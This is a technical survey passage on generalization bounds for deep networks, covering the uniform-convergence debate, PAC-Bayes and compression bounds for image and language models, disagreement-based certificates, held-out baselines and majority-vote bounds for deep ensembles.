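Nagarajan and Kolter's result concerns only training without explicit regularization, such as weight decay, and only two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training and true error in both directions. In the linear example, the gap is large only because a good classifier does badly on an unlucky sample. A generalization guarantee needs only the opposite direction, that a classifier with low training error does not have a high true error. That holds trivially here, since every classifier in the set has a true error near 0. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledged that their theorem does not exclude purely one-sided bounds, but argued that existing techniques bound both sides and are hard to make one-sided. They also showed that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

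### The reply: bound a stand-in instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted the examples but disputed the conclusion. They proposed to apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second predictor Q that behaves much like the trained predictor h but depends less on the details of the training set. The generalization gap of h then splits into three parts (all in expectation):

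true(h) − train(h) = [true(h) − true(Q)] + [true(Q) − train(Q)] + [train(Q) − train(h)].

Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle part. The other two parts measure how closely Q matches h on new data and on the training data.

Their main illustration is a simplified version of the spheres. The inputs are strings of bits, labeled by whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is right everywhere except on the mirror images of its training strings, in which every bit is flipped. With 100-bit strings and a million training examples, its true error is at most 10⁶/2¹⁰⁰, because a new string is almost never a mirror image. Uniform convergence fails as before, because the classifier is wrong on a sample made up of the mirror images.

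The surrogate forgets the first k bits of every training string and averages over random replacements. It still errs near the mirror images, but it spreads its errors over 2^k strings for each one. Negrea and colleagues proved that the expected gap of the original classifier is at most

(n − 1)/2^b + 2√(ln 2) · √( n · ((b − k)n + 1) ) / 2^k,

where b is the number of bits in a string. With b = 100 and n = 1,000,000, this is 14 for k = 20, 0.013 for k = 30 and 0.00001 for k = 40. If the surrogate discards 40% of the bits of each example, uniform convergence gives a strong guarantee for a classifier to which it does not apply directly.

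They also treated linear regression with more features than examples, where the fitted predictor passes exactly through noisy training data. The surrogate there is the predictor the same method would return if the labels had no noise. Uniform convergence bounds the surrogate's error, and a separate calculation bounds the error added by the noise. After correcting a mistake in an earlier version, they assumed the same conditions as an existing analysis and obtained essentially the same bound.

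The reply shows that uniform convergence can still be useful when it fails for h, but it is less convincing as an account of real networks. Both examples rely on a surrogate chosen by someone who understood the problem completely, and in the bit-string example, directly counting the mirror images gives a simpler and tighter bound on the error. Negrea and colleagues gave a general recipe, retraining on partly redrawn data, but did not use it to compute a bound for a practical network. They also warned that the decomposition is uninformative when Q ignores the data entirely or equals h.

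Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered a surrogate of this kind in their linear example, where deleting the noise weights leaves an accurate classifier with a small bound. In their view, this does not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes, because uniform convergence cannot extend the bound to it. The surrogate decomposition does extend the bound to the original classifier, but only with a separate argument that the two classifiers have similar true errors. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much an explanation may rely on that argument.

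### No bound is tight for all data

Gastpar and colleagues asked a broader question that does not depend on any proof technique. They asked whether a formula can take the training set and the learned classifier and return a number close to the true error, whatever the algorithm and the data distribution. They call such a bound uniformly tight. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) had evaluated more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks, with mixed results, and it was unclear whether a better formula could still be found.

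The theorem rules this out for overparameterized classes. If a class has a large VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples, every such formula misses the true error by about 1/8 or more in roughly half of the cases in at least one of two simple situations. The proof compares them:

1. Take d points that the class can label in every possible way. Choose one of the 2^d labelings at random as the truth, and draw n points uniformly with their correct labels.
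2. In the lucky situation, the algorithm happens to favor the true labeling and returns it. Its true error is 0.
3. In the ordinary situation, the algorithm returns a random labeling that agrees with the sample. At least half of the d points are not in the sample, and it gets about half of those wrong, so its true error is about 1/4 or more.
4. The training set and the returned classifier have exactly the same joint distribution in both situations, because given the sample, the truth is itself a random labeling that agrees with it.
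5. The formula therefore returns the same values in both situations, and no number is within 1/8 of both 0 and 1/4.

Knowing the training algorithm helps distinguish the lucky situation from the ordinary one, but Gastpar and colleagues proved that a conflict remains even then. Their example is parity, where the label records whether an unknown subset of an input's bits contains an odd number of 1s. Two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned rule has a true error of either 0 or 1/2. With fewer examples than bits, several rules fit the sample. An algorithm with a built-in preference for some family of rules learns those rules well. But when the true rule is outside the family, a rule inside it often fits the sample too. The algorithm then returns the wrong rule, and the sample doesn't reveal the error. For every algorithm with a preference of the kind they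 studied, any estimate of the true error is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 0.14 for some parity rule. For deterministic algorithms and at least six examples, the probability is at least 0.32. With 11 labels instead of two, the estimate is off by about 0.45 with probability 0.4.

The following table sorts bounds by what they use, as Gastpar and colleagues classify them:

| The bound uses | Examples | In overparameterized settings |
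|---|---|---|
| Training set, learned classifier and class | VC bounds, Rademacher bounds, spectral margin bounds, PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed starting distribution | cannot be tight for all algorithms and distributions |
| The training algorithm as well | some bounds for gradient descent | cannot be tight for all distributions if the algorithm learns certain families well |
| The algorithm and the data distribution | some information-theoretic bounds | can be tight |

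The theorem does not cover boosting with a small base class. A vote over 10,000 base classifiers is a linear rule in their 10,000 outputs, so its VC dimension is at most 10,000, compared with a million training examples. By the usual estimates, the theorem applies comfortably to large networks, since their VC dimension is at least roughly proportional to the number of weights.

The theorem gives equal weight to all labelings of the d points, and for a set of photographs nearly all of those labelings are noise. A bound could be loose on them and still be accurate on every task anyone cares about, so the theorem does not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that one may reject uniform tightness as a goal for this reason, or argue that certain bounds do not fit their categories. They conclude that a paper proposing a bound should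 state either the data distributions for which the bound is supposed to be tight or a property of the algorithm that avoids the conflict.

Gastpar and colleagues apply this to the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for real overparameterized networks, which Dziugaite and Roy computed for MNIST in 2017. In their view, these bounds rely on an unstated assumption about MNIST and SGD, for example that SGD finds a solution near its starting point where small changes to the weights barely affect the training error. Some information-theoretic bounds are also numerically tight, but Gastpar and colleagues argue that these do not show which property of the data and the algorithm made learning succeed, and so are about as informative as a held-out test set.

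## 2017–2026: Bounds that give usable numbers for neural networks

The norm-based bounds were vacuous because they had to cover every network with weights of a given size. PAC-Bayes bounds depend instead on how far training has moved a network from a guess made in advance. Since 2017, PAC-Bayes and several related methods have produced error bounds below the error rate of random guessing, first for small networks and later for language models with billions of weights. Most of these guarantees cover a noisy or compressed copy of a network and do not directly apply to the network a practitioner would deploy.

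### The PAC-Bayes theorem

David McAllester proved the first theorem of this kind in the late 1990s. It concerns a randomized classifier, which draws a new classifier h from a probability distribution Q for every prediction it makes. Before seeing the data, one fixes another distribution P, called the prior. After seeing the data, one may choose any Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over the n training examples, every Q satisfies

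true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

Both errors are averages over classifiers drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws. It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on classifiers that have low probability under P. The term ln(n/δ) accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. The theorem holds for any P fixed in advance, and a badly chosen P only makes the bound larger.

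In the running example, if P gives equal probability to all 10,000 classifiers and Q puts all its probability on one, KL(Q‖P) is ln 10,000, or 9.2, the same as the ln|H| term in the finite-class bound. If Q instead spreads evenly over 100 classifiers that do equally well, KL(Q‖P) falls to ln 100, or 4.6. A solution surrounded by many equally good ones therefore has a smaller penalty. P can also favor some classifiers over others, which lowers the penalty for the favored ones however large the class is.

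A sharper form of the theorem compares the two error rates through the function

kl(q‖p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is zero when q = p and grows as they move apart. With high probability,

kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

The bound is the largest true error that satisfies this inequality. If the training error is zero, the bound is roughly KL(Q‖P)/n with no square root, as in the finite-class bound for a classifier that makes no training mistakes.

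### Small networks on handwritten digits

The first non-vacuous results for networks with more weights than training examples came from Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They used 55,000 MNIST images and reduced the task to two classes, the digits 0–4 against the digits 5–9. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way with SGD.
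2. Let P be a normal distribution for each weight, centered on the random value that the weight had before training. All weights share one variance, picked from a fixed grid, and a union bound covers the choice.
3. Let Q be a normal distribution for each weight, centered at first on its trained value. Adjust the centers and the separate variances by gradient descent, with the PAC-Bayes bound itself as the quantity to minimize.
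4. Estimate Q's training error by drawing 150,000 networks from it, and solve the sharper form of the theorem for the true error.

A wide Q lies closer to P and has a smaller divergence, but it also includes worse networks. The procedure finds the widest region of good networks that it can around the trained one. The table shows three of their seven experiments:

| | One layer of 600 units | Two layers of 1,200 units | One layer of 600 units, random labels |
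|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Test error, ordinary network | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Test error, randomized network | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| KL(Q‖P) | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| Bound for the randomized network | 16.1% | 22.3% | vacuous |

In the smallest network, the divergence is only about 0.011 per weight. If P and Q had equal variances, a typical weight would lie about 0.15 standard deviations from its starting value. Most weights hardly affect the result, which makes the theorem's bound smaller. The VC dimension does not reflect this, and the best available upper limit on it for this network is 26 million, compared with 55,000 examples.

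The randomized network's training error is 2.8%. The sharper form of the theorem gives a bound of 16.1%, while the square-root form would give about 24.5%.

The guarantee covers the randomized network, which makes nearly twice as many test errors as the ordinary one. The ordinary network lies well inside the region that Q covers, but a bound on the average error over a region does not limit the error at one particular point in it. Dziugaite and Roy also report that held-out data gives an upper limit of about 3%, so their bound is about five times larger.

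### Measuring a network in bytes

The divergence can also be read as a description length. Suppose a fixed code writes each network as a string of bits, and P gives each network a probability of about 2^(−length). If Q is a single network, KL(Q‖P) is then about 0.69 times the length of its string in bits, plus a small correction. A network that fits its training data and has a short description must generalize, because there are few short descriptions and a union bound can cover them all. The argument does not depend on the number of weights before compression.

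Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this to existing compression software. For ImageNet, they compressed MobileNet, a network designed for phones, from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB by removing two thirds of the weights and rounding the rest to a short list of values. They then added random noise to the remaining weights. The predictions tolerate this noise, so the weights need less precision than their code provides, and the theorem subtracts another 102 KiB from the compressed size.

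The resulting 350 KiB correspond to a divergence of about 1.55 per training image. The compressed network had a training error of 35%, and with these two numbers the sharper form of the theorem gives an error bound of 96.5%. Random guessing among 1,000 categories errs 99.9% of the time, so the bound is barely non-vacuous. For top-5 error, which counts a prediction as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses, the bound is 89%. On MNIST with all ten digits, a network compressed to 6.23 KiB has an error bound of 46%. All three bounds apply to compressed networks with random noise.

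Zhou and colleagues consider a hypothetical network with 10% training error and 30% test error on ImageNet. If it could be compressed to 30 KiB, the same formula would give a bound of about 32%.

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) limited the number of trainable values from the start instead of compressing the network after training. They drew a random matrix with D rows and d columns, where D is the number of weights and d is much smaller. Training changed only d numbers, which the matrix converted into changes to all D weights. They rounded the d numbers to a few learned values and encoded them with fewer bits for common values. A fixed random seed reproduces the matrix and the starting weights, so neither adds to the length of the code. They chose d to minimize the bound and included the bits needed to specify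 d in that length.

For MNIST, the description took 0.38 KB, which has room for about 1,000 numbers at 3 bits each. These are the bounds with P fixed before any training data, next to the best earlier ones:

| Data set | Best earlier bound | Bound of 2022 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7% | 11.6% | 90% |
| FashionMNIST | 46.5% | 32.8% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 58.2% | 90% |
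| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 99.9% |

The guarantee covers a single compressed network that makes deterministic predictions. That network can be much less accurate than an ordinary one, because the smallest bound often comes from a network that takes fewer bytes but makes more training errors. The ImageNet network took up 46.3 KB, which gives a divergence of about 0.2 per image. With that divergence, an error bound near 94% implies that the network misclassified roughly 70% of its training images. Zhang and Louis object that a bound of this kind mostly measures how well the compression works.

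The compressed size depended on the structure of the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, no choice of d gave a bound below 100%. When they shuffled the pixels of every image, convolutional networks, which are designed for images, lost their advantage over plain ones and became harder to compress. A clear weakness of the method was that it favored networks with fewer weights, although larger ones usually generalize better.

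### Priors that have already seen data

The same paper reports much smaller bounds for a second procedure: 1.4% on MNIST, 16.6% on CIFAR-10, 44.4% on CIFAR-100 and 40.9% on ImageNet. This procedure trains a network on part of the training data, centers P on the trained network, and computes the bound from the remaining data. The theorem still applies because P is independent of the examples used to compute the bound.

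Lotfi and colleagues found that the best bound then came from leaving the network almost unchanged after training on the first part of the data, which made the divergence close to zero. The bound reduces to Hoeffding's inequality applied to a validation set, plus a small term for the choice of d. They compared a plain validation bound with earlier PAC-Bayes results that used such priors, and it was as good or better. They conclude that only their looser bounds, with P fixed before training, cover everything the network learned.

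Using a network pretrained on a different data set is intermediate between these two procedures. Starting from ImageNet weights lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%, because only the changes from those weights have to be described. The guarantee does not cover the pretraining.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) bounds the error rate of the model's top guess and its bits per dimension, the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that guesses uniformly among V tokens has a loss of log₂ V bits per dimension, so a bound above that value is vacuous. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, log₂ V is 15.6.

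One obstacle was that the theorem needs a bounded loss, but bits per dimension has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. The solution is to mix the model's probabilities with a small share α of uniform guessing. With α = 1%, a GPT-2 model's loss on one token is at most 22.3 bits, and the mixing raises the loss by at most 0.015 bits per token.

The other obstacle is that the theorem requires independent examples, but neighboring tokens depend on each other. The 2023 paper therefore treats each document as one example, which leaves far fewer examples than tokens. With 9 billion tokens in 10 million documents, the whole model would have to fit into about 180 KB for a penalty of 5 bits, while the smallest GPT-2 takes up more than 200 MB at 16 bits per weight. Lotfi and colleagues reached sizes on the order of 180 KB by training models from scratch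 inside a small random subspace, as they had for images, and by restricting the changes to each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices.

The method gave non-vacuous bounds for both losses on models with more than 800 million weights. Unlike in the image experiments, larger models had better bounds. The guarantee covers new documents from the same source, but it applies to models so compressed that they write ungrammatical text, according to the follow-up paper.

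That follow-up is by Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. It makes every token count:

1. At each position in the text, take the model's actual loss on the next token and subtract the loss one would expect on average, given everything that came before.
2. These differences depend on each other, but each has an average of zero given the earlier tokens. A sequence with this property is a martingale difference sequence.
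3. Azuma's inequality shows that the average of m such differences is almost as close to zero as if they were independent.
4. A union bound over models, weighted by P, extends the result to the trained model.

For the corpus of 9 billion tokens, a penalty of 5 bits now allows a model of about 160 MB, 900 times as large. Training no longer has to change, because ordinary quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, is enough. Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds on a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens for publicly available LLaMA models with 2 to 4 bits per weight. LLaMA2-70B, with 70 billion weights, takes up 17.5 GB at 2 bits per weight. With α = 1%, the penalty is about 4.3 bits, compared with 15 bits for uniform guessing. For a model with 7 billion weights, it is about 1.4 bits.

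These were the first non-vacuous bounds for language models that people actually use, except that the models' predictions were mixed with uniform guesses. The guarantee is weaker, however, because each expected loss in step 1 assumes the same preceding text as in the data set. The theorem therefore limits the loss on a fresh next token after a context already in the data set, and it doesn't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity is still informative, because many different tokens can plausibly follow the same context. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of this quantity had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks.

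### Prompts

A prompt is so short that it needs hardly any compression. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, studied models that classify images by comparing them with a written description of each category. People often adjust these descriptions until the error on a labeled data set falls, which could in principle cause overfitting.

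The finite-class bound shows why the risk is small. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows 50,000¹⁰ ten-token sequences, so ln|H| is 108. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the bound on the test error of a ten-token template shared by all categories is only 0.7 percentage points above its training error. A prior that gives ordinary English phrases more probability than random strings reduces this gap further. Akinwande and colleagues used a language model as the prior P and found bounds that were often within a few percentage points of the test error on ImageNet. The guarantee covers the deployed classifier and its classification error. It treats the pretrained model as fixed, so that model must not have been trained on the same images.

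### Unmodified networks and a counterexample

A bound for a compressed copy is of little use for the original network unless the two behave alike. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) aim to bound the original directly. They divide the input space into K regions, without looking at the network or its training set, and count the training examples in each. Their bound is the training error plus a penalty that depends on these counts, K and n. The penalty is smaller when the examples are spread evenly over the regions.

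They applied it to 30 public ImageNet networks with up to 645 million weights, using K = 200 and 95% confidence. All bounds were below 56%. For a large vision transformer, the bound was 30.0% and the test error 20.3%.

For most of the networks, the bound is the training error plus a constant that depends on how the regions were chosen but not on the network. The constant is 36.7 percentage points for randomly placed regions, 32.0 for regions based on another network's features, and 26.5 for regions fitted to the ImageNet validation images. Even 200 regions with exactly equal shares would give a constant of about 26 points.

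This cannot be a valid bound for a network trained on the same sample. In 2016, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an Inception network that fit 95.2% of random ImageNet labels. The images are the same, so the counts and the penalty are too, and the formula limits the network's true error to 4.8 + 36.7 = 41.5%. Its true error on random labels is 99.9%. The mistake seems to be in a step of the proof that bounds the gap for a fixed model and then averages over models, which loses the trained network's dependence on its own examples. Unless a further condition repairs the theorem, the 30 figures are not guaranteed to bound the true error.

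Than and Phan also report a quantity that has a correlation of 0.986 with test error across six networks. It is a weighted sum of the network's error rates in the individual regions, measured on the validation set, so it should closely match the test error.

### Certifying a network through a stand-in

In February 2026, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, found a sound route to the deployed network. It resembles the surrogate argument of Negrea and colleagues, but it yields a number. Let f be the deployed network and h a stand-in for which a good bound exists. If f is wrong on an input, then either h is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

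true error of f ≤ true error of h + probability that f and h disagree.

Estimating the disagreement requires only unlabeled inputs that neither network has trained on. The number of disagreements on m such inputs follows a binomial distribution, so one can compute an exact upper limit instead of using Hoeffding's inequality.

They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The test errors were 0.5% and 5.8%. They kept a fifth of the training data aside to measure disagreement and tried several kinds of stand-in, with these bounds for f at 99% confidence:

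| Stand-in | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Network that depends on few, chosen examples | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Randomized network with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| No stand-in, bound from weight norms | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |

The bottom row shows the norm-based approach's results on the same two networks. Bazinet and colleagues also computed a variant of Than and Phan's bound, which came to 86.6% and 90.6%, close to the error rate of random guessing on both tasks.

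The best stand-in is also the simplest. Its bound comes from testing it on the training examples outside its random subset, which requires no theory of model complexity. For the compressed network on CIFAR-10, its own bound was 20.2%, and its disagreement with the ResNet-18 added almost 15 points. The compressed network had also started from a network pretrained on half of the data, so its small size does not account for most of what it had learned.

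The inequality can also relate a network's error to that of its compressed copy without bounding either error. For DistilBERT and GPT-2, two language models that classify product reviews, reducing the weights to 4 bits changed the error by at most about 2 percentage points when the better of two training methods was used for each. Someone who already trusts the original model can use this figure to decide whether to deploy the compressed one.

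### Nearest neighbors and held-out folds

In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a k-nearest-neighbor classifier, which needs no training of its own, as a stand-in for the network. The network's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation. The classifier finds the k training images whose representations are closest to that of a new image and predicts their most common label. If the network has learned to place images of the same category close together, this rule works almost as well as the network.

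To bound the error of a network trained on all n examples, they proceed as follows:

1. Divide the training examples at random into five folds of equal size.
2. For each fold, train a network with the same settings on the other four folds.
3. On the held-out fold, measure the error of the nearest-neighbor classifier that uses this network's representations.
4. On the same fold, measure how often the nearest-neighbor classifier and the fold's network disagree.
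5. On separate inputs without labels, measure how often the fold's network and the network trained on all the data disagree.
6. Replace each of the three rates by an upper confidence limit and add them up. Report the smallest sum over all folds and seven values of k, with a union bound for the choice.

The sum is valid because the full network can be wrong only if it disagrees with the fold's network, the fold's network disagrees with the nearest-neighbor classifier, or the nearest-neighbor classifier is wrong. The sum does not include the number of weights. Its three rates measure, in order, how much the predictions change when a fifth of the data is missing, how closely the network's predictions follow the representation, and how well the representation separates the categories.

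For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the bound is 12.4% and the test error is 4.3%. Göring and colleagues split the bound into 5.7% for nearest-neighbor error, 1.8% for disagreement with the nearest-neighbor classifier and 1.2% for instability under the missing fold, which add up to 8.7%. Confidence limits would add about three points, which accounts for most of the gap between 8.7% and 12.4%. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of network has a bound of 44.6% and a test error of 19.4%. Göring and colleagues call their CIFAR-100 bounds the first non-vacuous ones for unmodified networks, which is consistent with the earlier bound of 44.4% because that was for a compressed network. Small vision transformers do worse, with a vacuous bound of 99.3% on CIFAR-100.

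The individual rates can locate a problem. Göring and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels. Test error rose near the width at which a network could just fit all its training labels, then fell at larger widths. The nearest-neighbor error fell steadily as width increased, and only the disagreement between the nearest-neighbor classifier and the network rose and fell. The representation was therefore improving even where test error got worse.

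Noise in the weights also affects the two classifiers differently, which may partly explain why PAC-Bayes bounds are loose. After they added moderate random noise to the weights of a ResNet-18, the network's accuracy fell to 67%, while the nearest-neighbor classifier still reached 84%. They also ran an experiment that destroys the clusters of same-category images, to test whether the clusters cause good generalization.

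The paper's 23.1% guarantee on ImageNet covers a nearest-neighbor classifier, not any neural network's own predictions. The classifier uses frozen representations from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Göring and colleagues used 40,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as neighbors and measured an error of 20.9% on the other 10,000. With no network to train, the two disagreement rates drop out, leaving an ordinary held-out test with a small allowance for trying seven values of k. A ResNet-18 with random weights gets 99.4% by the same method.

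### The held-out baseline

A plain test on 10,000 fresh examples adds only 1.2 percentage points to the measured error at 95% confidence, so a measured error of 5% certifies 6.2%. The exact binomial calculation lowers this to about 5.4%. The table applies the simpler calculation to the networks in this section for which a test error is available:

| Source and data | What the guarantee covers | Test error | Published bound | Limit from 10,000 fresh examples |
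|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, MNIST in two classes | randomized network | 3.4% | 16.1% | 4.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues, ImageNet | compressed network with noise | about 40% | 96.5% | about 41% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | deployed ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 17.4% | 7.1% |
| Göring and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | deployed ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 5.5% |
| Göring and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | deployed ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% | 20.6% |
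| Göring and colleagues, ImageNet | nearest-neighbor classifier on frozen features | 20.9% | 23.1% | 22.1% |

The held-out test does best in every row, and it applies to any classifier without modification. However, the labeled examples it uses are no longer available for training. For CIFAR-10, 10,000 examples are a fifth of the training set. Reusing the test examples loosens the bound surprisingly little. If someone compares 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 examples and picks one with 5% error, the finite-class bound with |H| = 1,000 still gives an upper bound of 7.2% on its true error.

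Göring and colleagues do not have to withhold labeled data from training, since the deployed network trains on all of it and the extra 10,000 inputs need no labels. But their bound could be smaller without the nearest-neighbor classifier. The held-out fold has labels, so one can measure the error of the fold's own network there, and that error is never larger than the sum of the two rates they use instead. If that error were 5%, adding the instability term would give a bound of about 8% instead of 12.4%. The nearest-neighbor classifier shows where the errors come from, but it makes the bound looser.

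The CIFAR-10 results with bounds below 20% all rely on testing some network on examples it did not train on. The best bound that uses neither held-out examples nor pretraining is 58.2%, for a compressed network.

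## 2017–2026: Bounds for ensembles of neural networks

A deep ensemble, like a boosted classifier, predicts by vote, but its voters are neural networks. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method in 2017, and it often predicts better than a single network. The margin bounds for boosting are vacuous for such a vote. PAC-Bayes bounds are usable for these ensembles, as they were for single networks, but the usual way of bounding the vote's error from its members' errors introduces a factor of up to 4.

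### How errors cancel

Suppose five classifiers each err on 10% of inputs, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them err on the same input, which happens 0.86% of the time. For an odd number M of two-label classifiers with independent errors, each with an error rate of at most p < 1/2, Hoeffding's inequality gives

error of the vote ≤ exp( −2 · ((M + 1)/2 − Mp)² / M ).

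With 25 members and p = 0.1, this is 0.00015, and it goes to zero as M grows.

Real networks gain far less from voting than networks with independent errors would. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, trained ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. A single network had a test error of 8.2%, and an ensemble of 24 had 6.2%. If the errors were independent, a vote of 24 such networks would be wrong on about one in ten million images. The networks mostly fail on the same images, so voting removes only a small part of their error.

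Members' errors can cancel only if the members differ. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, attribute most of the difference to the random starting weights and a smaller part to the random order of the training examples. Bagging makes the members differ more, but each member then sees fewer distinct examples, and deep networks perform worse as a result. In Hauptvogel and Igel's experiments, bagging raised the error of the ResNet20 ensemble from 6.2% to 7.1%.

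### Why the boosting bounds do not carry over

Margin bounds for boosting can be small because the base class is small. In a deep ensemble, the base class contains every network that the chosen design can express. Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 network with one layer of 600 units had 471,000 weights and was trained on 55,000 images. If we use the number of weights as a rough stand-in for the VC dimension, the complexity ratio d/(θ²n) is 8.6 even at the largest possible margin, θ = 1, compared with 0.001 in the running example for boosting. Because the ratio is already above 1, removing a logarithmic factor would not make the bound useful.

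The 2002 margin bound, which has no logarithm, is also uninformative for a network architecture that can fit any labels on the training set. Such an architecture has a Rademacher complexity of 1, so the bound's main term, 4/θ times that complexity, is at least 4, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The margins also carry little information. Five equally weighted members allow only the margins ±0.2, ±0.6 and ±1, and ten members allow steps of 0.2. Large networks usually classify every training example correctly, and then every training margin is exactly 1. This also happens when networks memorize random labels, so a margin bound takes the same value in both cases.

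If ten trained networks are evaluated on examples that none of them has seen, they form a fixed base class of ten classifiers, with ln|H| = 2.3. Margin bounds then apply, but they are still loose when there are few held-out examples. With 10,000 examples and θ = 0.2, the 2002 bound with the constants from its proof adds 0.49 to the margin loss. The bounds that work better for deep ensembles also use held-out data, but they don't use margins.

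### Twice the average error, or four times the tandem loss

For a given input, let W be the fraction of the voting weight held by members that get it wrong. The vote can be wrong only if W is at least 1/2, which means 2W is at least 1. The vote's error is therefore at most the average of 2W over inputs, which is twice the weighted average error of the members. A PAC-Bayes theorem limits the error of a member drawn at random according to the weights, so doubling that limit bounds the vote's error. This factor-two bound is the oldest link between PAC-Bayes theory and votes.

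The bound does not depend on whether the members are wrong on the same inputs. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) applies the same argument to W², where W is the weighted fraction of members that are wrong on an input. When the vote is wrong, W is at least 1/2 and 4W² is at least 1, so the vote's error is at most four times the average of W². That average, which the paper calls the expected tandem loss, is the probability that two members, drawn independently according to their weights, are both wrong on the same input.

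Take ten equally weighted members that each err on 10% of inputs. The two bounds, computed from the exact probabilities, depend on how the errors overlap:

| Members' errors | Error of the vote | Factor-two bound | Four times the tandem loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| independent | 0.002 or less | 0.20 | 0.076 |
| on separate inputs | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The tandem-loss bound is the smaller of the two only if a second random member errs less than half of the time when the first one does. The factor 4 is exact when, wherever the vote errs, exactly half of the weight is on members that err. If all members err on the same inputs, the bound is four times the vote's actual error.

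Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, rewrite the tandem loss as the members' average error minus a diversity term, which measures how much the members differ in being right or wrong. They compare this with an older identity for predicting numbers, in which the squared error of the average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. For example, if two networks predict 3 and 5 and the truth is 4.5, their squared errors average 1.25, the variance is 1, and the average prediction of 4 has a squared error of 0.25. For classification, the result is an upper bound instead of an equality, and the majority vote's error is at most 4 times the difference between the average error and the diversity term.

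### A worked example

To turn the inequality into a guarantee, Masegosa and colleagues applied a PAC-Bayes theorem to pairs of members. Let T be the tandem loss measured on n held-out examples, π a set of weights fixed in advance, and ρ the weights of the actual vote. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error of the vote ≤ 4 · ( T/(1 − λ/2) + (2·KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (λ(1 − λ/2)·n) )

for every ρ and every λ between 0 and 2 at once. One can therefore choose the weights on the same held-out examples that certify the result.

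Consider 10 members, 10,000 held-out examples, T = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, with π giving all members equal weight:

1. The logarithm is ln(2 · 100/0.05) = ln 4,000, or 8.3.
2. If the vote keeps equal weights, KL(ρ‖π) is 0. The best λ is 0.21, and the expression in the large brackets is 0.0335 + 0.0044 = 0.038.
3. Multiplying by 4 gives 0.152.
4. The divergence is largest if the vote puts all its weight on one member. It is then ln 10, or 2.3, and the bound rises to 0.161.

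The bound is thus about 0.16 at most. Changing one ingredient at a time, with equal weights, shows what makes it large:

| Change | Value |
|---|---|
| none | 0.152 |
| drop the part of the logarithm that grows with n | 0.140 |
| unlimited held-out data | 0.120 |
| factor 1 instead of 4 (no longer a valid bound) | 0.038 |

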